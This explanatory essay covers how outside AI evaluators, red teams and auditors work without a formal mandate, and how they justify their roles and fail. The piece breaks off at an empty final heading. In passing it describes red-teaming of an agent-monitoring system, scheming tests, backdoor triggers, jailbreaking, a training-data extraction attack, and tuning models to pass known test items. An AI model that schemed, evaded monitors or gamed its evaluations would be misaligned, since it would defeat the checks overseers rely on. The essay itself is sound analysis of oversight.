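# How outside AI auditors, red teams and advisory bodies work without a formal mandate, and how they fail

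## What it means to oversee AI without a mandate

Outside oversight of artificial intelligence is the checking of AI systems and the companies that build them by people who do not work for those companies. Government institutes do some of it, but charities, start-ups, university groups and campaigners do most of it. These groups lack a mandate, that is, authority to oversee granted by a law or a public body. A developer, the company that trains the AI system being checked, may invite such a group in, hire it, argue with it or ignore it.

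### What a tester works with

A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps on its own. During training, the developer periodically saves the weights, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Testers who receive an early checkpoint are not testing the version the public will use. This already mattered in 2023, when a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. That team later became METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, repeats the caveat that a reliable judgement of the launched model would still require tests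 on its final version and fine-tuning (further training) by ARC itself.

Few testers have access to a model's weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long review of outside checks with a proposal for better ones, found that most have only "black-box" access. They send requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program query another, and see only the replies. When they test an agent, they run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that keeps its actions from affecting real systems unless the isolation fails. The developer may then mention the work in a system card, the report it publishes with a new model about abilities, risks and tests.

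Testers who see anything unreleased usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids them to reveal what they learn. They may also have to keep information from their own colleagues. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

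### Kinds of check

A developer runs a first-party check on its own product. A second-party check comes from someone with a stake in dealings with the developer. Manufacturers use the term for a customer's inspection of a supplier, but in writing on AI it often means a check by a contractor the developer hires. A third-party check comes from someone outside those dealings, such as a university group that tests a chatbot on its own initiative.

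People in the field call almost any outsider a third party, paid or not, so readers can learn little about an outsider's independence from the label alone. Bogen (2025) offers a better test in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group in Washington. She grades checks as low, medium or high in independence according to whether the developer controls which systems the checker examines, which questions the checker may ask, and what the checker may publish. A paid contractor who is free to publish could score higher on this scale than an unpaid volunteer whose report the developer can veto.

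*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations from 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them, and found that developers had run 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside organisations recur across companies, and some of them take money from developers they help to evaluate. The count covers only evaluations that developers chose to disclose.

The terms "evaluation" and "audit" describe the kind of check, regardless of who does it. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For instance, the security company Irregular measured the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5. An audit checks a system, practice or claim against a stated criterion and ends in a reported judgement. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research, asked whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and judged that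 it did not adequately support it.

The difference between the two has consequences. An evaluation can end in a number, whereas an audit needs something to measure the number against, and developers have often supplied nothing precise enough. As Brundage and colleagues point out, confirming that a company "thought about safety" before a release would be worth very little. They reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous checks with deep access to non-public information, and they wrote that nothing in the field yet met that definition at the end of 2025. (They also count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, so the line is not a sharp one.)

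A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before others do. METR did this in March 2026 to the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Bogen distinguishes two aims of red teaming. Discovering unforeseen harms requires many different people who are free to explore, while checking whether a particular safeguard holds requires specialists and a fixed protocol. An organiser who recruits people to discover new harms but then reports on whether a safeguard holds has tested the wrong thing.

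A scorecard grades several companies side by side, mostly from public documents, as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index does. Advice is a recommendation from someone with no power to decide. For example, Apollo Research, which tests models for "scheming" (covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend), wrote a playbook to help governments prepare for a loss of control over AI, according to its *About Apollo*.

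### Where a role comes from

An outsider can get a role in four ways: by law, by contract, by invitation, or by deciding to take it.

When an overseer has a legal mandate, the party it oversees cannot refuse scrutiny. In the United States, for example, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect and discipline the firms that audit company accounts. AI law has so far tended to create a demand for checks without appointing anyone to do them. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent external evaluation, provided they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but signatories who comply gain a presumption that they meet the EU's AI Act. Although the law creates the need for this work, the company appoints the evaluator.

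Under a contract, the developer and the evaluator both have obligations. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee and refuses any fee that depends on the result, according to its *Our norms*. An invitation is looser, because the developer can withdraw access. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but uses the model access and free usage that developers provide. The two forms overlap, since an invited evaluator may well sign a non-disclosure agreement, which is also a contract. The important difference is what the developer owes the evaluator when the next model arrives, which is usually nothing after an invitation.

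A group acting on its own initiative needs nobody's consent to buy a subscription, read a company's published promises, or download an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has released to everyone).

One organisation can hold several of these roles at once. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 published risk assessments from March 2023 to September 2026. METR marks 19 of them "Partnership" and the other three, which cover the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen, "No company involvement". METR also has a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office and receives funding from the UK AI Security Institute. It advises developers on their safety policies and reviews the risk reports of some of the same companies. METR's independence is therefore best judged separately for each piece of work.

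### The main kinds of group

The groups differ most in who could make them stop.

| Kind of group | What they do | Who let them in | Who pays | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluators (METR, Transluce) | Test models, review risk reports, build open tools | Developers, by invitation; nobody, for public models | Donors and foundations; for METR, public bodies too | Developers, by ending access; donors |
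| Evaluator turned company (Apollo Research) | Tests for scheming, sells a monitoring tool | Developers, mostly by contract | Clients, investors, some philanthropy | Clients; its board and investors |
| Commercial testers (Irregular, Faculty) | Test and attack models to order | Developers or governments, by contract | Clients and investors | Clients |
| Campaigners and scorecard makers (The Midas Project, Future of Life Institute) | Track promises, grade companies, press for change | Nobody | Donors | Donors; courts, if they break the law |
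| Self-formed association (AI Evaluator Forum) | Sets terms and standards for evaluators | Its own founders | No funder named in its open letter | Members, by leaving |
| Government body (UK AI Security Institute) | Tests models, funds research, advises ministers | Government; developers, for access to models | Taxpayers | Ministers; developers, by refusing access |

Groups move between rows. Apollo Research, which many people still think of as a nonprofit, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that may earn profits while its charter commits it to a public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its tests. It raised money from investors, set up a separate product team, and reserved a board seat for a director specifically charged with putting the mission first. It aims its monitoring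 tool first at businesses at the frontier of building or using AI agents, so a developer could both buy Apollo's product and be tested by Apollo.

Nonprofits can also be paid for their work. The nonprofit FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges developers market rates where practical and caps this income at 10% of its revenue. Transluce, which builds open-source tools for examining AI systems, says in *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* that philanthropy pays for those tools.

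The AI Evaluator Forum has gone furthest in setting rules on its own authority. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories and responds to developers who had called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The letter lists what companies would have to grant to make this work credible and cites the forum's own standard, AEF-1, as an example. It links to three early adopters of the standard, Transluce, METR and SecureBio, and staff of all three signed the letter in a personal capacity. This is respectable support from within the field, but nobody outside the field has given the forum authority to set its rules.

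The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, has a mandate but no power to compel developers. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers set it up, fund it and answer for it in Parliament. No statute obliges a developer to give the institute a model, so it has to ask for access, much as a nonprofit does. It also cannot fine a company or block a release. It can hire experts, sign agreements with developers, fund outside research and warn ministers, who can propose laws. Although access is voluntary, Brundage and colleagues report that the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. They also count these government tests among the few cases of deeper access.

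### Why outsiders fill the gap

Developers know far more about their systems than anyone else. They hold the training data, the internal test results, the records of misuse and the plans for the next model. Outsiders who get early access seldom have more than a few weeks, sometimes only days, and they work with a fraction of the developer's computing power. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole specialised workforce, including government institutes, is probably a few hundred full-time people. Developers could narrow the knowledge gap by publishing more, but they couldn't close it, because some details that outside experts need would also help thieves or attackers.

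The other reason is legal. Until recently few laws required any outside check on an advanced model, and the first that do are only now taking effect. Other industries went through the same stage, often with serious harm. The United States began requiring drugs to be approved before sale only after a medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937. In the meantime AI developers have judged their own work. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Speakers there also noted that researchers who look for ordinary software flaws have reporting channels and legal protections that AI testers lacked.

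Private groups may not be the right ones to fill the gap. Brundage and colleagues argue that they are, under public supervision, because most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and because private auditors spread power over AI more widely. Several of them would gain from this arrangement, since the group includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and Brundage heads an institute that promotes such audits. The British institute's record also somewhat weakens the argument about expertise, since it shows that a government can build a capable testing team if it is willing to pay for one.

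### How it goes wrong

Overreach is claiming or using more authority than a group's evidence, competence or standing supports. It can start with other people, who easily turn a system card's mention of a short pilot test into a claim that someone has audited the model. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR tried to stop this by describing its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal piloting and stating that it did not yet have the formal arrangements it thought evaluators needed.

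Incompetence can be a lack of skill, and the results of red teaming depend heavily on the testers' skill. Capable people can also be incompetent testers when they do not know what they are testing. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that change a model during an evaluation, or quietly substitute a weaker version when their servers are busy. Incompetence usually produces false assurance, which is confidence based on a check that could not have found the problem. Even a good test sets only a lower limit on the harm a model can do, because the model may be capable of worse behaviour than the testers saw.

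Displacement happens when a group that has taken up an oversight role crowds out regulators, other auditors or affected people. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic who wants to prevent human extinction, bluntly argues that evaluation groups draw in employees and funders who share that concern, yet consistently avoid the subject in public. The claim about public silence does not fit METR well, since METR says on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems. The claim about employees and funders is harder to dismiss, because people and money that go to testing are not available for campaigning or drafting laws.

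Dependence contributes to all three. An evaluator that has just criticised a company's model needs the same company to provide the next one, which Brundage and colleagues see as an implicit pressure to soften findings. The same need may lead a group to accept three days of access when the work takes three weeks, or to leave a flattering description of its role uncorrected. Donors can exert similar pressure, and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found the money concentrated in a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Harsh findings do not always end a relationship. Four months after METR faulted Anthropic's risk report, it published an assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 that it again marked as a partnership. However, METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, and a company that shut it out would attract notice, which a smaller group could not count on.

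## Choosing a role and justifying it

A group without a mandate has to decide whether to act, which role to take, and how to justify taking it. The first decision is easy to rush. Doing nothing is better when another group already runs the same check well, or when the check is so weak that it would mostly produce false assurance.

The choice of role matters because people use "oversight" for very different acts, which require different levels of authority. Suppose a tester finds that a model broke into 12 of 50 practice servers. Reporting that result requires the least authority. She needs more to say that it breaches the developer's own safety policy, more still to say that 12 is too many whatever the policy allows, and the most to say that the developer must not release the model.

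### From reporting to deciding

| Step | Example | What the group needs | How a group oversteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report facts | Irregular measures GPT-5's hacking skills | Competence and lawful access | It presents a narrow test as a finding about safety in general |
| Judge against someone else's standard | The Midas Project compares a company's conduct with its promises | A clear standard and a fair reading of it | It fills gaps in the standard with its own preferences and does not say so |
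| Set the standard | The AI Evaluator Forum writes AEF-1 | Agreement from those who must follow it, and a hearing for those it affects | It presents a proposal as the settled rule of the field |
| Decide what a company may do | A regulator blocks a release | Legal power and a route of appeal | It treats its advice as binding, or lets others call it approval |

Measuring, judging, setting standards and making decisions require increasing authority, and an outside group overreaches when it takes on one of these roles without the authority it needs. Anyone may publish a true measurement, and readers can check it or ignore it. A judgement can drive away a company's customers, so the company can fairly ask who wrote the standard and whether the group interpreted it correctly. Whoever sets a standard for acceptable risk also speaks for people outside the company who will live with that risk. Only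 the law can bind a company to a decision against its will. A contract can come close. A developer could promise to hold back a model until a named evaluator agrees, but the evaluator would have only the power the developer chose to give it.

Bodies with a mandate often handle only one step of the process. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how the European Union's AI Act divides the work for high-risk systems such as face recognition. The legislature wrote the requirements. Member states designate "notified bodies", independent organisations that will check some of these systems against the requirements once the rules apply. Notified bodies may not add requirements of their own.

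### Five claims and what they justify

An essay in The Regulatory Review distinguishes two kinds of private authority. Authority is delegated when a state gives a private body some of its own, and entrepreneurial when the body sets out to win followers by itself. In the essay's sample of 152 environmental agreements from 1902 to 2002, states delegated authority persistently, but to a limited extent. Nearly all outside AI groups are entrepreneurial in this sense, so they have to give people a reason to accept them.

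The obvious justification for an outside group's role is expertise. Expertise qualifies a group to report findings and to judge whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion, which is a question of method, but it doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (Black, 2008), which analyzes regulators that often lack state backing, gives the example of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. The legal scholar Michael Froomkin accepts ICANN as a technical coordinator but rejects it as a maker of broader policy, because it decides behind closed doors with few participants. Expertise is also narrow. A team that is good at measuring hacking skills has no special standing to say whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly, and applicants could reasonably reject its judgment.

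A group may argue instead that nobody else is doing the work. That is a good reason to start, but not to claim the role permanently, because a regulator or a better-equipped group may arrive. A government may also have chosen to leave the gap. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order revoking AI policies that his administration saw as barriers to innovation, and Verma and colleagues suggest that auditing requirements may be among the policies lost. A developer could therefore say that elected leaders had considered outside checks and declined to require them. This is a fair objection to a private group that tries to impose a rule, but a weak one to a group that publishes measurements, because the government has not forbidden checks by declining to require them.

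Other groups point to harm suffered by the people they speak for. Harm can justify an investigation and the choice of what to investigate. The news organisation ProPublica needed no mandate to examine COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for the US justice system, and Verma and colleagues credit it with revealing bias against defendants of colour. ProPublica still had to choose which kinds of error count as unfair, so its role also rested partly on the third step. It is harder for a group to know what the people it speaks for want, and those people have the best grounds to reject its claim to speak for them. Defendants can object if a group misrepresents them. A group that speaks for future generations may have a strong moral argument, but people who are not yet born cannot object, so nobody can confirm or withdraw its role.

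An invitation from the developer justifies an outside group's use of the access on the agreed terms. It gives the group no authority over the developer and no authority to act for the public, who did not issue it. A developer that invites a group to test is also not asking for its approval. An invitation is a much weaker defence against a charge of bias than against a charge of trespass, because a rival company or an ordinary user could reasonably say that the developer picked a tester it liked.

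The last claim is that the public will approve in the end. Eventual approval would be some evidence that the role was worth taking, and it may justify carrying on. But it can't justify the work in advance, and anyone harmed along the way may reject it whatever the majority later thinks. Approval is also hard to detect. In *Organizational Legitimacy*, a review of research on how organisations gain acceptance, Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016) note that surveys of the general public about specific organisations are relatively rare. They also argue that most people take most organisations for granted most of the time. Public silence about an AI evaluator therefore most likely means that few people have thought about it.

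### How groups win acceptance

Sociologists who study legitimacy look at audiences because a sound claim can still fail to persuade anyone. Deephouse and colleagues define an organisation as legitimate when people perceive it as appropriate by the rules, values, norms and definitions of their society. This definition covers whether people accept a group, not whether they should. Legitimacy also differs from popularity, since people can accept a group's place without liking the group.

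In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) distinguished three kinds of legitimacy by why people accept an organisation. Legitimacy is pragmatic when they accept it out of self-interest, moral when they approve of what it does, and cognitive when it makes sense to them and they take it for granted.

A single outside test for scheming, like those Apollo Research sells, could have all three kinds of legitimacy. The developer may value the test because faults are cheaper to fix before release. A researcher may respect it because the evaluator refuses fees that depend on the result. A journalist may assume that outsiders check new models, having seen such checks mentioned in system cards. In the research that Black summarises, pragmatic legitimacy (the developer's kind) is the least durable and cognitive legitimacy (the journalist's) is the most. Cognitive legitimacy is also the most dangerous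 kind for an evaluator, because people who take a check for granted don't ask whether it could have found the problem. Deephouse and colleagues separate "accepted" organisations, which nobody has examined lately, from "proper" ones, which somebody has examined and passed. An evaluator should want to be "proper", although Deephouse and colleagues consider that position less secure.

Black is most useful on what happens when a regulator's audiences want different things. A regulator without a legal mandate can't fall back on the law. It needs people to change their behaviour voluntarily, so it has to win over both the companies it wants to influence and the allies who put pressure on them. She groups these audiences' demands into four kinds: that the regulator follow written rules and fair procedures, pursue the right ends, be effective and expert, and be democratic. Expertise and democracy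 often conflict, because companies want specialists on the governing body and everyone else wants a broader membership. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, tries to balance its members by dividing votes among environmental, social and economic chambers. ICANN kept changing its membership and structure to answer different critics and, on one account she cites, ended up with little legitimacy from anyone.

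METR faces conflicting demands. Its confidentiality rules reassure developers, but a reader who judges oversight by its openness will count them as a defect. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* calls for louder public warnings about extinction, which might please campaigners and unsettle some developers. METR can't fully satisfy all of them, and it would do better to say openly which demands it has put first.

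Allies can also ask for something in return. Black describes how the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, asked the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help with enforcement. To get their help, the task force had to stop blacklisting countries that did not comply. An AI group that wants a government institute or a developer as a partner should decide beforehand which methods it would not give up.

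Markets are another source of authority. Benjamin Cashore's *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002) applied the distinction between pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy to private forest certification schemes, which bypassed the state and worked through the supply chain. If buyers prefer certified timber, a logging company has a commercial reason to follow the scheme's rules.

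*Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development* (Levin, Cashore and Koppell, 2009) describes how certification schemes grow, following a model that Cashore had developed with Steven Bernstein. The first companies to join already meet much of the standard, or want to repair their reputation after campaigners shamed or boycotted them. The rest stay out until the scheme relaxes its standard. If its founders refuse, the industry may create a rival scheme, as happened in forestry. A scheme that gets through this stage can win support across the sector, and companies and campaigners then treat it as a proper place to settle disputes.

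AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is at the start of that path. The three early adopters that the forum lists are evaluators, whereas the forestry schemes signed up the companies whose conduct they wanted to change. If large business customers refused to buy from any developer that denied evaluators the conditions in AEF-1, the forum would have real power over developers without any law. If forestry is a guide, some developers would then press for a weaker version or write their own. Buyers' preferences would largely decide how strict the standard became, and many of the people at risk are not buyers. For example, a thief could use a capable model to steal the savings of someone who has never paid its developer anything.

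Levin and colleagues also describe a more modest arrangement. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, let rich countries meet part of their targets through projects in poorer ones, which were also supposed to promote sustainable development. Critics found that few did. The Gold Standard, a private certification scheme, began checking for those benefits, so governments did not have to reopen the treaty. An evaluators' standard could similarly fill a gap in the EU's Code of Practice by helping to define a qualified external evaluator. It would gain some authority from a public rule and be easier to defend than a standalone standard.

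### Apollo Research's case for auditing

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) is a good example of a group arguing for its own role, partly because it discusses at length what could go wrong. A theory of change explains how an activity should lead to a result. Apollo's begins with a causal chain that runs from the training data and computing power, through the model's abilities, to the tools and users the model gets after release, and auditors can look for problems at every link.

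Tests reduce risk most directly when they show that a model is dangerous and the developer then does not release it or give it certain tools. Apollo argues that tests need not catch every flaw, since each one they catch lowers the risk. It also expects tests to help safety research. If a developer discovers only after release that a model pursues unintended aims, the first mistake could be a catastrophe. Reliable tests would let developers make that mistake in the laboratory, learn from it and try again. A striking demonstration, such as one of superhuman hacking skills, might also persuade policymakers to act.

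Apollo Research argued in 2023 that outsiders should do some of this work because employees may go easy on colleagues and an outsider can compare several companies. It added that external auditors had no direct profit incentive to push AI forward as fast as possible. That last argument is harder for Apollo to make in 2026, because it now answers to investors and would presumably sell more of its monitoring tool if businesses used more AI agents. Its tests may be as good as ever, but it needs to restate the argument to account for these incentives.

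Apollo's list of possible audits also covers the whole scale from reporting to deciding. Testing a model's abilities is reporting. Checking compliance with limits on computing power, where such limits exist, is judging against someone else's standard. Apollo wanted auditors and developers to write technical guidelines together, which is setting a standard. It also wanted audits of training plans to control which capabilities a system acquires, which comes close to deciding what a company may build.

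Apollo Research saw that it lacked the authority for the last of these. It wrote that auditors could make only non-binding recommendations, and that there was "not much point in doing audits" if these did not lead to interventions that improve safety. It wanted regulators to choose the auditors and to enforce action on their findings. It also listed ways audits could do harm, such as creating false confidence or giving developers legal protection after an accident.

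Apollo still works mostly under contracts with developers, so the condition it set remains largely unmet. Part of its argument still holds, because developers sometimes act on findings voluntarily, as they did when government institutes reported problems before release, and evidence can inform policymakers even if its author has no power. But without a regulator, the argument fails in the hardest case, where the tester thinks a model is too dangerous and the developer wants to release it anyway.

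Someone could accept all this and still hold that only public bodies may judge how much risk is acceptable. On this view, a test might suggest that a model makes serious cyberattacks more likely, but it can't show whether the model's benefits justify that risk. The answer depends on who benefits and who gets attacked, and people will weigh those differently. Voters can remove a government that judges the risk badly, and courts can overturn a regulator's decision, but the public has no comparable power over a private evaluator.

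Apollo's position is fairly close to this one, since it wants regulators to have the final power. The two views differ over what should happen until regulators have that power. Where no public body judges the risk, the developer does, and it has a great deal to gain from release. An outside group that calls a model too dangerous is then disputing a private decision, and it takes no power from the public. Governments have their own interests too. They may want a model for military or commercial reasons, and people in other countries who share the risk can't vote in their elections.

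The argument for public bodies does hold against an evaluator that declares a model "safe enough" as if that were a test result, and against any arrangement in which an evaluator's private threshold becomes the rule in practice without public debate. An evaluator can reduce both problems by publishing its threshold, saying who chose it, and reporting the measurement separately, so that readers who reject the threshold can still use the measurement.

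### Questions to answer before work starts

A founder should be able to answer these questions in writing, and a sceptic can fairly ask to see the answers.

- What would people not know if the group did nothing, and who else could find it out?
- Which of the four steps will the group take? What will it say when a journalist or a minister asks it to take the next one?
- If it judges, who wrote the standard, and what will the group do where the standard is vague?
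- Which claim supports the role, and what happens to the role if that claim lapses, for instance because the developer withdraws its invitation or a regulator starts work?
- Who could reasonably reject the claim, and has the group asked them? A founder who can't think of anyone has probably not looked.
- Which audience could end the work by withdrawing its support, and what would the group refuse to do to keep it?
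- If the test finds something serious, who can act on it, and what will the group do if they don't?
- What would persuade the group to hand the role over or stop?

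## Examining a system without the developer's consent

If a developer does not want its product tested, a group with good reason to test it can still do so as an ordinary customer, provided the product is on sale. The group would have to negotiate any further access. It chooses its own questions and publication date, but it sees less of the system than an invited tester might and takes on legal risks that a contract would have settled.

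### The procedure

Uninvited auditors have borrowed much of their method from software security, where researchers report a flaw privately, give the company time to fix it, and then publish. An uninvited audit of an AI product has seven steps.

1. **Choose a claim or product.** A narrow target works best, such as a company's statement that its chatbot refuses to help with fraud. Nobody can establish from a customer account that a model is "safe".
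2. **Collect outputs through public access.** The group records the date, the version, the settings and the exact inputs, because the company may change the product the next day. Chatbots also vary their answers, so the group has to try each input many times.
3. **Measure.** The group decides what counts as a failure before it looks at the results.
4. **Notify the developer.** The report needs enough detail for the developer's engineers to reproduce the failure.
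5. **Allow time for repair.** The usual period in software security is 90 days.
6. **Publish.** The group releases its method, its results and the developer's reply, and leaves out details that would mainly help attackers.
7. **Test again.** The group repeats the test and adds new examples, since the developer may have fixed only the ones it was shown.

In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that telling ChatGPT to repeat one word forever sometimes made it reproduce text from its training data, including people's contact details. They reported this to OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

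### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-documented uninvited audit is older and concerns simpler software. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that classified faces in photographs as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (under the name Face++) sold these products through APIs, so the auditors could use them as any paying programmer would. The audit did not include Google, which offered no public product of this kind at the time.

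The two researchers needed a new set of photographs, because lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing test set and 86% of another. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types, which the researchers grouped into "lighter" and "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the new set.

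Overall, the products gave correct answers 88% to 94% of the time. The failures appeared only when Buolamwini and Gebru combined gender with skin type. To check whether poor photographs explained these failures, they looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of consistent quality. The pattern held, and every error Microsoft's product made on that subset involved a darker-skinned woman. They did not claim that skin colour alone caused the errors, since the training data might also have lacked certain face shapes or styles of dress.

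The companies received the paper, with their names removed, on 19 December 2017, 52 days before the *New York Times* named them on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

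| Company | Named in 2018 | Error on lighter-skinned men, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |

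These figures, often cited as proof that naming companies works, are good evidence that it worked on the three companies named. All three improved within seven months, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence because nobody had tested those two in 2017. They may also have improved and still performed worse than the named three in 2018.

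In the second test, the auditors also measured a 17.0% error rate for IBM's software on darker-skinned women, which the company's own reporting would have hidden. IBM had announced a rate of about 3.5% on its own copy of the test, but it had counted only the faces on which its software was at least 99% confident.

The audit had limits. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared, so the audit was not wholly independent of the companies it tested. However, the paper describes the photographs well enough for others to rebuild the test. The companies could also have tuned their products to portraits like these, and their repairs covered only one task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 programs, many of which had a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that some wrongly matched African-American and Asian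 faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

### What a customer's access cannot show

*Gender Shades* showed that the products failed on darker-skinned women but could not show why. Microsoft's and Megvii's products returned only "male" or "female", so the auditors could not see how close each decision had been. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what it lets an auditor do.

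| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to inputs of the auditor's choice | Standard tests and attacks that need only the replies |
| Grey-box | Some inside information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word | Attacks guided by that information |
| White-box | The weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to fine-tune it | Stronger automated attacks, study of how the model reaches an answer, a search for dormant abilities |
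| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, internal test results | Tracing a fault to its source, checking the developer's own methods |

A black-box auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so she tends to find the failures she thought to look for. She may miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave when a particular phrase appears. She also can't test the product's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that screens messages. If the filter is responsible, a business customer who buys the model without it would get a more dangerous product than the one she tested. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

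*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives black-box access more credit, treating it as the minimum an auditor should have because it yields concrete evidence about how a specific system behaves in practice. The two papers can be reconciled. A harmful answer obtained through a customer account shows that the product could give that answer on that day, but a thousand harmless answers show much less, so an uninvited group should be wary of publishing a clean result at all.

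Money and influence are at stake in this dispute. Three of the Casper paper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which needs deep access for its business. The paper quotes Google, on the other side, as telling EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code.

Developers publish little that would fill the gap, and recently they have disclosed less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 for openness, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

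Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model without asking the developer, and this ease of access affects which models people study. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that most independent attacks on released models concentrated on Meta's downloadable Llama models, where a researcher has no account to lose, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. A closed product with strict enforcement could therefore get less scrutiny even if it has more users.

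### Terms of service and computer-misuse law

The most immediate risk to an uninvited auditor is a ban. Developers' terms of service generally forbid common safety-testing methods, such as "jailbreaking" a model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards) or asking it for abusive text. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. The one case they describe in detail is that of their co-author, the artist Reid Southen. He showed that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or refund. Opening new accounts cost hundreds of dollars and was made harder by blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses. A banned group can also lose other work that depends on the same model.

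The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986) makes it a crime, and grounds for a civil suit, to access a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. Researchers worried for years that breaking a website's terms might count as unauthorised access. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. A federal trial court in Washington, D.C., ruled in March 2020 that breaking such terms does not by itself violate the Act's ban on unauthorised access, though its ruling does not bind other courts. The Supreme Court similarly narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but left open whether a contract term alone could put information off limits.

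In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy guides federal prosecutors only, so a company can still sue. It also defines the research as testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", which doesn't obviously include checking whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programs for outsiders to report flaws, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

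Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. AI researchers petitioned for an exemption, and in 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it. A tester may also commit a crime because of what a model produces, for example by getting an image generator to make sexual images of children, and no promise from the developer could protect her.

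Laws differ outside the United States, and an auditor who collects other people's posts or messages also faces privacy law. A group should pay for legal advice before it collects anything, because if it breaks the law in collecting data, it can't undo that by deciding not to publish.

### Safe harbour and flaw disclosure

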